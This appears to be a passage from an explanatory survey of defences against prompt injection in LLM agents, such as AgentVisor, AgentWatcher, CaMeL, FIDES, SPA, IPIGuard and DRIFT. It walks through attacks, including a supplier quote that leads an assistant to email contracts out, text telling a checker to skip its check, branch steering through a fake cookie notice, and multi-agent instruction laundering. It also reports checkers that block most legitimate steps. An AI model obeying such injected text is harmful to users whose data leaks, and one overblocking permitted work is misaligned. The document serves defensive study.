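The attacker's text may mislead a checker that reads it, just as it misled the agent. *AgentVisor* (Ying, Wang and colleagues, April 2026) therefore keeps outside text away from the checker. The checker sees the operator's instructions, the user's request, the proposed call and a short record of earlier calls. The record lists each tool's name and arguments with a brief summary or status of the result, but not the result itself.

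The checker applies three tests in order:

- *Suitability* tests whether the operator's instructions allow this assistant to use the tool.
- *Taint* tests whether the purpose of the call follows from the user's request or from a legitimate earlier step.
- *Integrity* tests whether the arguments match the people, files and amounts that the user or the record specified.

The integrity test can catch a changed account number. If a call fails any test, the agent receives an explanation and a list of constraints, and rewrites the call once.

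The software then runs the rewritten call without checking it again. If the assistant responded to the correction by proposing another email to the same address, the email would go out. This didn't seem to matter in the tests, where allowing two or three rounds of correction left the attack success rate at 1.73%. But those tests used handwritten attacks, and an attacker who knew about the gap might exploit it.

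On AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as the agent and Gemini 2.5 Flash as the checker, AgentVisor cut the success rate of the strongest attack from 45.14% to 0.69%. The agent completed 85.00% of clean tasks with or without AgentVisor. All the clean-task rates in this comparison are multiples of 2.5%, which suggests they come from only 40 tasks. If the checker spoiled one task in 20, a sample that small could easily fail to show it. The checks increased the average time for a clean task from 6.45 to 9.10 seconds.

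Ying and colleagues also removed parts of the design to see what each contributed. Attack success rose to 13.33% without the taint test and to 8.89% without the integrity test. When the system blocked bad calls without letting the agent correct them, completion of user tasks under attack fell from 66.67% to 13.33%.

In a further test, injected text told the checker to skip its security check. None of these attacks succeeded, as one would expect with a checker that never reads the text. A bridging step would be a harder test, because it makes the call look reasonable. In the supplier example, the outcome may depend on how the record summarises the quote. The contract email has no apparent purpose if the record shows only that the assistant read a quote, but it looks like the next step if the record includes the requirement that existing customers verify a contract to get the lower price.

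### AgentWatcher

*AgentWatcher* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2026), also from April 2026, takes nearly the opposite approach and shows the checker the outside text that seems to have influenced the call most. It finds this text using attention weights, numbers inside a language model that indicate how strongly the model draws on each piece of its input. The software selects the three passages with the highest weights, along with some surrounding text. A small monitor model then reads these passages, the user's task, the proposed call and a list of rules, and explains whether the passages contain an injection. If it finds one, the software can stop the agent and warn the user.

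The weights come from Llama-3.1-8B by default, because a commercial model's own weights are usually unavailable. The Llama weights are only an estimate of what influenced the agent. This imprecision hardly mattered on AgentDojo, because a version that gave the monitor all the text did about equally well. Selecting passages helped more with some kinds of long document.

With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, AgentWatcher cut attack success from 31% to 1%, while the share of clean tasks completed fell from 73% to 70%. AgentWatcher was also tested on a more demanding benchmark from *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026). Every task in it requires replanning and includes a helpful third-party instruction, such as a checkout page's instruction to log in first. No attack succeeded on this benchmark, and GPT-4o completed 48.3% of clean tasks, compared with 53.3% without a defence in the original study, a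 difference of three tasks out of 60.

Each check took 8.2 seconds on an A100 graphics processor, so checking every step of a 20-step task would add almost three minutes. Wang and colleagues recommend running the monitor only before risky actions, such as shell commands.

One of the monitor's rules exempts benign instructions that are "necessary to fulfill the target task", so the monitor has to determine whether a bridging step is necessary. Wang and colleagues also suggest that operators add a rule that treats instructions as benign if they come from a source the user named. If the user asks the agent to read an email from Alice, for example, the monitor would accept instructions in Alice's email. But the office assistant's user named the supplier's quote, so under this rule the monitor would also accept the passage about verification. It might still flag the passage under another rule,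 against taking money or data.

### Relevance and authority

These checkers mainly judge relevance, which is whether a step would help with the user's task if what the agent has read is true. They give less weight to authority, which is whether the user or operator requested the step or left the choice to whoever requested it. Of the two, a bridging step can establish only relevance.

The office assistant's possible steps show how the two can differ:

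| Proposed step | Relevance to the comparison and meeting | Authority | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a price list that the quote refers to | Relevant, because it may change the price | Implied by the request to compare the quote | Run it |
| Search the user's files for an existing contract | Relevant, if existing customers pay less | Probably implied, because the search only reads the user's own files | Run it |
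| Email the contract to the verification address | Relevant, if the supplier's claim is true | None, because only the supplier asked for it | Ask the user |
| Send a birthday greeting that the user added to the request | Irrelevant | Given by the user | Run it |
| Change the user's password | Irrelevant | None | Block it |

The supplier's document prompted the first two steps, which the user never named. A checker that rejected every such step would make the assistant much less useful. The third step differs because it sends a document out of the company. A sensible policy might let outside text provide facts and suggest files to read, but never authorise the agent to send, spend or delete anything.

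Even this policy needs exceptions. Logging in at a shop sends a password to an outsider, and the request for it comes from the shop's page. The user authorised this indirectly by asking the agent to buy something there. The checker therefore has to infer how far the user's permission extends, and it may allow too much or too little.

Benchmarks have rarely tested for excessive caution. Li and colleagues count only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks that require replanning, so a checker can do well there while rejecting most steps that the user didn't mention. On AgentDyn, two filters that look for injected instructions reduced GPT-4o's completion of clean tasks from 53.33% to 10.00% with one and to zero with the other. Progent, which bases its permissions on the user's request and so comes closer to testing authority, reduced completion to 6.67%. Li and colleagues found that it struggled to assign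 permissions accurately among so many tools, and that over a long task it ended up blocking almost everything useful.

Some users also hand over their authority without specifying what they want done. Jia and colleagues give the example of an agent asked to complete a to-do list, which receives the user's actual instructions in a tool's output. If a stranger can add an item to that list, it will look as relevant and authoritative as the user's own items. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that agents are most vulnerable when given this kind of request. On an undefended GPT-4o-mini, a standard attack succeeded 87.5% of the time when the user left the choice of action to outside text, 63.9% when the user specified only the action, and 43.3% when the user specified the action and all its details.

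A checker has to know where a request came from to judge its authority. AgentVisor's checker doesn't receive the source text, while AgentWatcher's monitor does but may allow a request that seems necessary. If the software traces the verification address to the supplier's quote, as it could for an approval prompt, the checker can refer the email to the user without determining whether the verification service is real.

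### Checking the whole plan

Harm can also come from a combination of steps that look safe on their own. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues test this in *Semantic Intent Fragmentation*, a paper for a 2026 symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), using requests from a company's own users. Nobody injects any text, so these aren't cases of sub-goal injection, but they are relevant to whether a checker should judge single steps or whole plans.

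In one case, a user asks for a continuous feed of customer account data to a cloud dashboard, so board members can view it on their own devices. The agent plans to extract, reformat and publish the records. Each step looks routine, but company policy forbids publishing personal data outside the company without a data protection agreement.

The study used 14 such requests from finance, information security and human resources. An open OpenAI model with 20 billion parameters turned each one into a three-step plan. Two safety classifiers checked each of the 42 steps on its own and flagged none. Another model then judged each plan as a whole and had to cite the policy clause that the plan violated. It labelled ten plans unsafe, so the paper reports an attack success rate of 71%. This judge and fixed rules about data flow together detected all ten attacks and raised no false alarms on eight harmless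 plans. Ahad and colleagues conclude that checking the plan before dispatch is "both necessary and sufficient" to close the gap.

The results don't show that the plan-level judge is sufficient. Fourteen plans scored at least 4 out of 5 on a separate test for policy violations. The judge labelled ten of them unsafe and was uncertain about the other four. Only plans that the judge labelled unsafe counted as confirmed attacks, so it was bound to detect every confirmed attack. If all 14 were real violations, the judge caught only ten, and the data-flow rules caught three of the other four. Some of those four may have been harmless, since the separate test also flagged 36% of compliant versions of the requests. The false-alarm result is weak too, because zero false alarms out of eight is consistent with a true rate of up to about 31%, at 95% confidence.

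The results also don't show that plan-level checking is necessary. When a language model looked for violations within single steps, it found at least one in each of the 14 plans, and Ahad and colleagues acknowledge that every attack was visible at that level. The two classifiers that missed the attacks were general content filters, which weren't designed to enforce the company's data rules. The paper's theorem that no better step classifier could close the gap assumes that every step is safe on its own, but the violations found within single steps undermine that assumption.

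The study does support giving the checker more context. In Hossain and colleagues' auditor example, only the earlier copying revealed the problem. A checker with access to the earlier steps can detect such copying without approving a complete plan in advance. AgentVisor's record of past calls provides some of that history.

Checking the plan only before dispatch would also miss the office assistant's fifth step, which isn't in the first plan. The software would have to check the plan again after every change.

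Ahad and colleagues also checked whether each step advanced the user's goal, and every step in all 14 plans passed. Such a check can't protect a company from its own user, so the rules against publishing the data have to come from the operator.

### The cost of false alarms

A checker that rarely makes mistakes can still interrupt many tasks, because it judges every step. If it wrongly flags each legitimate step with probability p, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a task with n legitimate steps is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At a 2% false-alarm rate per step, a 20-step task has about a 33% chance of being interrupted.

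| Legitimate steps wrongly flagged | Clean 4-step tasks interrupted | Clean 20-step tasks interrupted | Clean 50-step tasks interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 2.0% | 4.9% |
| 0.5% | 2.0% | 9.5% | 22.2% |
| 2% | 7.8% | 33.2% | 63.6% |
| 5% | 18.5% | 64.2% | 92.3% |

To interrupt no more than 5% of 20-step tasks, the checker could be wrong on only about one legitimate step in 390.

In practice, false alarms are unlikely to be independent, since a checker that misunderstands a request may wrongly flag several steps of the same task. With a 2% false alarm rate per step and 20 steps per task, the share of tasks interrupted could be as low as 2%, if all the false alarms fell in the same tasks, or as high as 40%, if no task had more than one. Either way, the average is 0.4 false alarms per task.

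Attacks are also rare compared with ordinary work. If one task in 1,000 contains an attack and the checker always catches it, a user with 20-step tasks would see about 330 interrupted clean tasks for every real attack, which would encourage approval fatigue. Checking only the steps that send, spend or delete something would cut the chance of a false alarm in a 20-step task from 33% to about 4%, assuming the task has two such steps.

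An interruption doesn't always ruin the task, because Task Shield and AgentVisor let the agent try again. But checking each step can still disrupt many tasks. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) estimates that an agent would complete 42% to 61% of clean AgentDojo tasks if software audited each call against the request, compared with 67.1% without a defence. On those figures, the audit would disrupt 9% to 37% of the tasks the agent could otherwise finish. The estimate comes from replayed logs, so the agent had no chance to recover.

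*CT0* (2026) reports live runs with two guards on 32 AgentDojo tasks. One guard reduced successful attacks from 16 to 4 out of 64, but also reduced completed clean tasks from 23 to 13. The other allowed only 2 attacks and still let the agent complete 22 clean tasks. Better security therefore doesn't always require more interruptions, and a study that reports only attack success wouldn't show how differently these guards affect clean tasks. AgentLAB's results for its injection detector leave out clean tasks.

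### Attackers who adapt

Ma and colleagues found that published defences generally protect agents less well against attackers who adapt to them than against a fixed set of attacks. Some developers report that their defences have passed adaptive tests. *PromptArmor* (2025), which describes a defence that uses a language model to find and remove injected instructions, reports consistently low attack success on AgentDojo, even when software had optimised the attacks against the defence. Wang and colleagues' own implementation of PromptArmor reduced the success rate of a fixed attack only from 22% to 14%. The protection may depend heavily on which model does the filtering.

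Other researchers accept the criticism and try to improve the check. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) averaged the success rates of the most successful attack on each of several defences for a small Qwen model, and found 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. The paper attributes this to defences that judge what the agent reads without ensuring that its actions fit the user's task, and to training examples that cover too few attack strategies. It proposes training a model to reason about whether an action fits the task. This may help a checker reject a step with a weak justification, but it still mainly tests relevance, so the office assistant would still need the user's approval before emailing the contracts.

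## Fixing the plan before untrusted text is read

In the plan-then-execute approach, the agent fixes its tool calls before it reads any untrusted text, so an attacker's text cannot add a step. The developer then does not have to rely on a program that checks each step and can misjudge one. But the approach limits how far the agent can respond to what it reads.

### How plan-then-execute works

The planner writes the whole plan from the user's request and the tool descriptions, and software then runs it. Tool results can fill in values, such as the price in the supplier's quote, but the software blocks any tool call that isn't in the plan.

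An ordinary written plan does not give this protection. *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2026) examines recorded runs, and in 56 of them (38.1%) the agent ended the task with planned steps undone. In one run, a search failed at step 1 and the agent announced an answer without attempting steps 2 to 6.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) borrows the term control-flow integrity from systems security for the property that an enforced plan provides. An agent has this property if every tool call follows a program that depends only on trusted information, such as the user's request and the tool descriptions. The program may contain conditions, so untrusted data can still decide which prewritten branch runs, but can't create a new one. The attacker's step a never runs if no branch contains it, however persuasive the attacker's text is. Control-flow integrity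 doesn't restrict the values that the permitted calls use.

### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and others introduced in 2025, builds on a pattern that the programmer Simon Willison had proposed two years earlier. It has three parts:

- A trusted model reads the user's request and writes a Python program containing every tool call. It never sees what the tools return.
- A quarantined model reads untrusted text in order to extract or summarise something. It has no tools.
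- An interpreter runs the program, records where each value came from and who may receive it, and checks these records against a policy before each tool call.

The program provides control-flow integrity, and the policies limit what an attacker can do by changing values. For example, a policy can forbid the agent to email private data to anyone without permission to read it. Both protections depend on the user's request and the tool descriptions being trustworthy. The policies also require someone to write a correct and complete policy for each tool, which Girrens and Wang consider a weakness of the design.

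In *DRIFT*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested CaMeL on AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini, and no attack succeeded. The agent completed 35.4% of user tasks under attack and used about seven times as many tokens as an undefended agent, which completed 48.3%. These figures come from the developers of a competing defence, and GPT-4o-mini is a weak planner by current standards. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested an extension of CaMeL on five models and found that it tended to reduce task completion less as the models became more capable.

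### The supplier's quote under CaMeL

For the office assistant, the trusted model might write this program:

```
quote  = read_file("supplier quote")
terms  = quarantined_model("Extract the price and terms", quote)
budget = read_file("purchase budget")
note   = quarantined_model("Compare price and budget", terms, budget)
create_event("Review meeting", guests=colleagues, attachment=note)
```

The attacker's passage arrives in line 1 as part of the value of `quote`. The trusted model has finished its work by then and never receives the passage. The quarantined model reads it in line 2. Suppose the passage causes that model to write that existing contracts must first go to an outside address. The interpreter only stores this output as text in `terms` and moves on to line 3.

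The attack therefore fails between lines 2 and 3, where an ordinary agent would have chosen its next tool call with the supplier's claim in its context. The program has no line that sends email, so the interpreter doesn't need a policy to stop the contracts from being emailed out. The claim may still appear in the note, and the user can then decide whether to phone the supplier.

The same program also limits what the assistant can do for the user. If the quote offers a lower price to existing customers, the assistant can't look for a contract to find out which price applies. The trusted model could have included a contract search, but only if it had planned for this case before the quote was opened.

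### FIDES

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues developed in 2025, lets the planner choose one tool call at a time, as in an ordinary agent, but controls what enters the planner's context. Every piece of data has an integrity label, trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label listing the people who may read it. Data that combines several sources is untrusted if any source is untrusted, and only people who may read all the sources may read the result. In the supplier example:

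readers(note) = readers(quote) ∩ readers(budget)

The supplier may read its own quote but not the company's budget, so it may not read the note.

When a tool returns untrusted data, the software stores the data in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to another tool or have a quarantined model process it. It can also open the variable, but its context then becomes untrusted. Before each tool call, the software applies two policies:

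- A consequential call, such as a payment, must come from a trusted context. For a message, the developer can require a trusted recipient while allowing untrusted text in the body.
- Everyone who will receive the data must have permission to read it.

If the planner opens the quote and accepts the supplier's claim, the first policy blocks the email. The second policy stops the assistant from inviting an outsider to the meeting with the note attached, even though that attack adds no step to the plan.

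Costa and colleagues prove that the confidentiality labels enforce *explicit secrecy*, meaning confidential data can't flow directly to someone who isn't allowed to read it. An observer could still infer something about the data from which tools the agent calls. The proof assumes the labels are correct, and the threat model treats the user's messages and the tool descriptions as trusted.

The table shows the percentage of AgentDojo tasks that GPT-4o completed when nobody was attacking.

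| Environment | Ordinary agent, no policies | Ordinary agent with policies | FIDES with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

With the policies on, AgentDojo recorded three successful attacks against FIDES, but Costa and colleagues inspected them and judged that none was real. With the policies off, 21 real attacks succeeded, compared with 152 against the ordinary agent. Hiding untrusted text therefore helps considerably, but the guarantee comes from the policies.

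Averaged across the four environments, FIDES completed 50% of tasks, compared with 84% for the unprotected agent. Costa and colleagues call the loss of utility modest, but their figure of 6.3% is for o1, a stronger reasoning model, with policy checks turned off. Better models do help, since o1 with the checks on completed 68% of travel tasks, compared with 41% for GPT-4o.

Costa and colleagues also knew the attacks when they labelled the data in this test, and marked a field as untrusted if at least one of AgentDojo's attacks used it. A company labelling its own data would not have a list of the fields attackers will use, and might trust one that an attacker can write to.

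### SPA

SPA (2026), by Girrens and Wang, fixes the whole plan and extends the protection to later requests. The planner runs once per request and writes the plan in a small language with six types of step: retrieve a stored result, call a tool, ask a quarantined model, show something to the user, choose between branches, and repeat steps.

The language has no arithmetic or user-defined functions, so software can trace where every value will go before any tool runs. The software rejects the plan if untrusted data would reach a tool that requires trusted input. If untrusted data decides whether a branch runs, every step in that branch counts as untrusted. The planner gets no second attempt after a rejection, because repeated feedback could let it revise an unsafe plan until the plan passed.

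After each request, the software stores every result as a value, a label and a description. Later planners receive only the description, which an earlier planner wrote from trusted input. In the earlier invoice example, an agent retrieves an invoice on Monday and the user asks it to pay on Tuesday. Using the description, Tuesday's planner writes a step to retrieve the stored invoice details without receiving the invoice's text, so an instruction hidden there can't change the plan. The account number is still labeled untrusted. If the payment tool requires trusted input, the software rejects the plan, which protects the user from a changed account number but also blocks payment of a legitimate invoice.

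Girrens and Wang tested SPA with GPT-5.4 nano on AgentDojo and on a version that splits each task into several requests. The table shows completed clean tasks and successful attacks.

| Version of SPA | One request: tasks | One request: attacks | Several requests: tasks | Several requests: attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed plan | 53.0% | 0.4% | 62.5% | 0.3% |
| Fixed plan with labels | 29.0% | 0.0% | 35.3% | 0.2% |
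| Fixed plan, tool descriptions hidden | 14.1% | 0.0% | 12.6% | 0.0% |
| Fixed plan with labels, tool descriptions hidden | 6.7% | 0.0% | 9.7% | 0.0% |

Without labels, only four of 949 attacks on single requests succeeded. Adding labels stopped those four but cut the share of tasks completed by 24 percentage points, and about 53% of runs ended because the software rejected the plan. The 0.2% in the second row may overstate the risk. If that test also had 949 attack runs, 0.2% is two runs. Girrens and Wang report two runs that AgentDojo scored as successful attacks even though SPA had rejected the plan.

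Labels may still be necessary despite the low rates, because the test attack mostly plants instructions, which a fixed plan already ignores, whereas labels mainly help against plausible false values. The attack also barely tests delayed injection, as Girrens and Wang caution. When they let later planners read stored values without labels, attack success rose only from 0.3% to 0.6%. They compared versions of SPA with one another, so the results don't show how often the attack would have worked on an ordinary agent.

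### Attacker-chosen values and branches

An, Zhang and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *IPIGuard* that a fixed plan doesn't protect the values inside its steps, such as the account number in a payment. Policies like those in CaMeL and FIDES can protect those values only if they specify which accounts or sources to trust.

An attacker can also exploit conditions in the plan. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The trusted planner can't see the screen, so its plan has to cover whatever might appear, such as a cookie notice or a login page. These plans averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and about four branches for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo. About half of each plan was fallbacks that didn't run. On OSWorld, a set of computer tasks, this design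 kept up to 57% of the performance of frontier models.

Foerster and colleagues then attacked it with a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The plan allowed the agent to dismiss cookie notices, so the agent clicked the fake one and went to the attacker's site. They call this branch steering. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) classifies it as a failure of *data-flow integrity*, in which false data satisfies a condition or fills in a value without adding any instruction to the plan.

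Policies are hard to write for such agents because a click at a given position can log in, delete a file or open an advertisement. Foerster and colleagues considered two partial remedies: comparing the screen with the page's underlying code, and using a second model to confirm each reading. They also devised an attack to show the limits of each.

Branch steering also means that a more thorough plan isn't always safer. Suppose the office assistant's planner writes a branch that finds and emails documents if a supplier requires them. An attacker then only has to state that requirement in the quote, and the agent emails the contracts by following a step that the trusted planner wrote. Preparing more branches lets the agent finish more tasks, but an attacker can also use any branch that sends, spends or deletes something if they can satisfy its condition.

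### Tool descriptions, stored plans and chains of agents

If a calendar tool's description says users must archive their contracts with an outside service before booking, the planner may include that step, and the software will then enforce it.

SPA can hide the real tool descriptions from the planner. A model invents the tools that the user's request seems to need, the planner writes a plan with them, and a later stage matches the invented tools to installed ones. About three-quarters of runs failed at the matching stage, which explains the low completion rates in the last two rows of SPA's table. For now, a company would probably do better to review the descriptions of tools it installs.

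The guarantee also ends if an attacker can edit the stored plan, because the interpreter would run an inserted line like any other.

Passing work between agents can hide where an instruction came from even when every agent runs CaMeL, as Peters-Gill and colleagues found. In their test, a user asks for a summary of job applicants to go to Julie on Slack:

1. An orchestrator asks a database agent for the applicants' details. The database contains an instruction to send them to an outside address as well.
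2. A quarantined model summarises the result, and the summary carries the instruction along.
3. The orchestrator puts the summary into a written request to a notification agent.
4. The notification agent treats the whole request as coming from its user, so its trusted planner reads the attacker's instruction. It writes a program that messages Julie and also emails the outsider.

Julie still gets her summary, so the attack adds a subtask. Each agent followed its program, but the third agent's program came from untrusted text. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran the test without any security policies, and a rule about recipients might have blocked the email. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels, so the receiving planner sees only the instructions.

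On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL applied to each agent separately, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Given the 0.2% rate, standard attacks seem to exploit this gap only rarely. An attacker who knows about it could do better, as the test with Julie shows.

### Requests whose steps are in the data

If a user says "do what this email asks", nobody can list the steps before reading the email. Foerster and colleagues describe this as a fundamental limitation of CaMeL and FIDES. An and colleagues argue that users should avoid such requests, which also make injected instructions harder to recognise. Their advice is reasonable for security, but handling correspondence is one of the main reasons people want an office assistant.

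Costa and colleagues suggest limiting what an email can pass to the planner. A quarantined model reads the email and picks from a fixed list of actions, such as scheduling a meeting, sending an out-of-office reply or forwarding the email, and the planner sees only that choice. The answer to a yes-or-no question carries a single bit, which is too little to hold an instruction. An attacker can still write an email that leads the model to choose forwarding, so every action on the list has to be acceptable even if an attacker chooses it. Costa and colleagues left this feature out of their AgentDojo tests, so its effect on task completion is unknown.

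By their classification, about 20 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks are data dependent, mostly in banking and Slack. A plan with conditions can handle some of these, because the planner can prepare a branch for each likely result. AgentDyn's tasks are much harder. They all require replanning, and CaMeL completed none of them with any model tested. No attack succeeded either, but this is little evidence of security when the agent couldn't complete any tasks.

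CaMeL also failed the 18 of AgentDyn's 60 tasks that Ma and colleagues class as fully specified by the user, so open-ended requests don't fully explain this failure. Ma and colleagues didn't run CaMeL on AgentDyn themselves because it would need extensive policies for each environment. Some of its failures may therefore come from missing policies or from steps the planner didn't anticipate, such as logging in before paying.

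### Allowing some steps to be added

A developer can recover some of the lost tasks by letting the agent add steps after it reads untrusted text. IPIGuard and DRIFT, both from 2025, do this by applying different rules to steps that only read data and steps that change something.

In IPIGuard, the planner draws up a graph of tool calls, with an arrow wherever one call needs another's result. As the agent works through the graph, it fills in missing values and may add calls to read-only tools, but the software blocks any new call to a tool that changes something. For the supplier's quote, the assistant could search for an existing contract and find out which price applies, but it couldn't email the contract.

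The contract could still be sent out as an attachment to the meeting invitation, because creating the invitation is already in the graph. To make this less likely, IPIGuard prompts the model to put any instruction it finds into a new tool call instead of altering a planned one. The software then returns a fake success message without running the new call. This defense depends on the model following the prompt, and An and colleagues attribute the remaining successful attacks to rare cases in which it doesn't.

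DRIFT's planner writes a minimal sequence of tool calls and a checklist for their arguments. The agent can depart from the sequence freely to read data. If an unplanned call would write data or contact someone outside, a model checks whether the call fits the user's intent, and the software asks the user if it doesn't. Before the agent stores tool results, another model removes any instructions in them that conflict with the user's request.

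Both teams removed parts of their designs to measure what each part contributed. All the tests below used GPT-4o-mini on AgentDojo with an attack disguised as an urgent message.

| Design | What the agent may add after reading | Clean tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRIFT, plan only | Nothing | 43.22% | 2.14% |
| DRIFT, plan and judge | Reading, and other calls that the judge approves | 58.48% | 5.41% |
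| DRIFT, complete | The same, with conflicting instructions removed | 57.29% | 1.35% |
| IPIGuard, graph only | Nothing | 52.58% | 3.18% |
| IPIGuard, graph and read-only additions | Reading | 64.95% | 4.77% |
| IPIGuard, complete | Reading, with fake calls for instructions | 69.07% | 0.64% |

In DRIFT's tests, undefended agents completed 63.55% of clean tasks, and attacks on them succeeded 30.67% of the time. In IPIGuard's tests, the figures were 68.04% and 27.19%. So letting the agent add steps recovered most of the lost tasks in both designs, but more attacks succeeded until the last component was added. That component depends on a model in both designs, so the low final attack rates are test results and are not guaranteed.

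Li and colleagues found that fixed and adjustable plans had similar success rates on tasks of up to two tool calls, but the fixed plans' rate dropped sharply from three calls onward. Most AgentDojo tasks in their analysis needed fewer than three calls, so averages on that benchmark probably understate how often fixed plans would fail at ordinary office work. Of the defences they compared on AgentDyn, DRIFT had the best balance, but they report that all performed poorly.

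The two designs offer different guarantees. IPIGuard's software never runs an unplanned call to a tool that changes something, even if injected text has misled the model. However, this guarantee depends on read-only tools being harmless. Opening a web page can leak private data contained in its address, although An and colleagues regard a visit to an attacker's website as having no real-world impact. It would be safer to treat requests to outside sites as actions.

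DRIFT offers no comparable guarantee, because its judge can approve an unplanned email. Li and colleagues tested attacks designed to get past the component that removes instructions, and the success rate rose only to about 2%. They didn't attack the judge, which they consider out of the attacker's reach. But the agent may propose a call because of something it has read, so a bridging step could mislead this judge as it can other step checkers. The agent would then send the contracts without the user seeing a request for approval.
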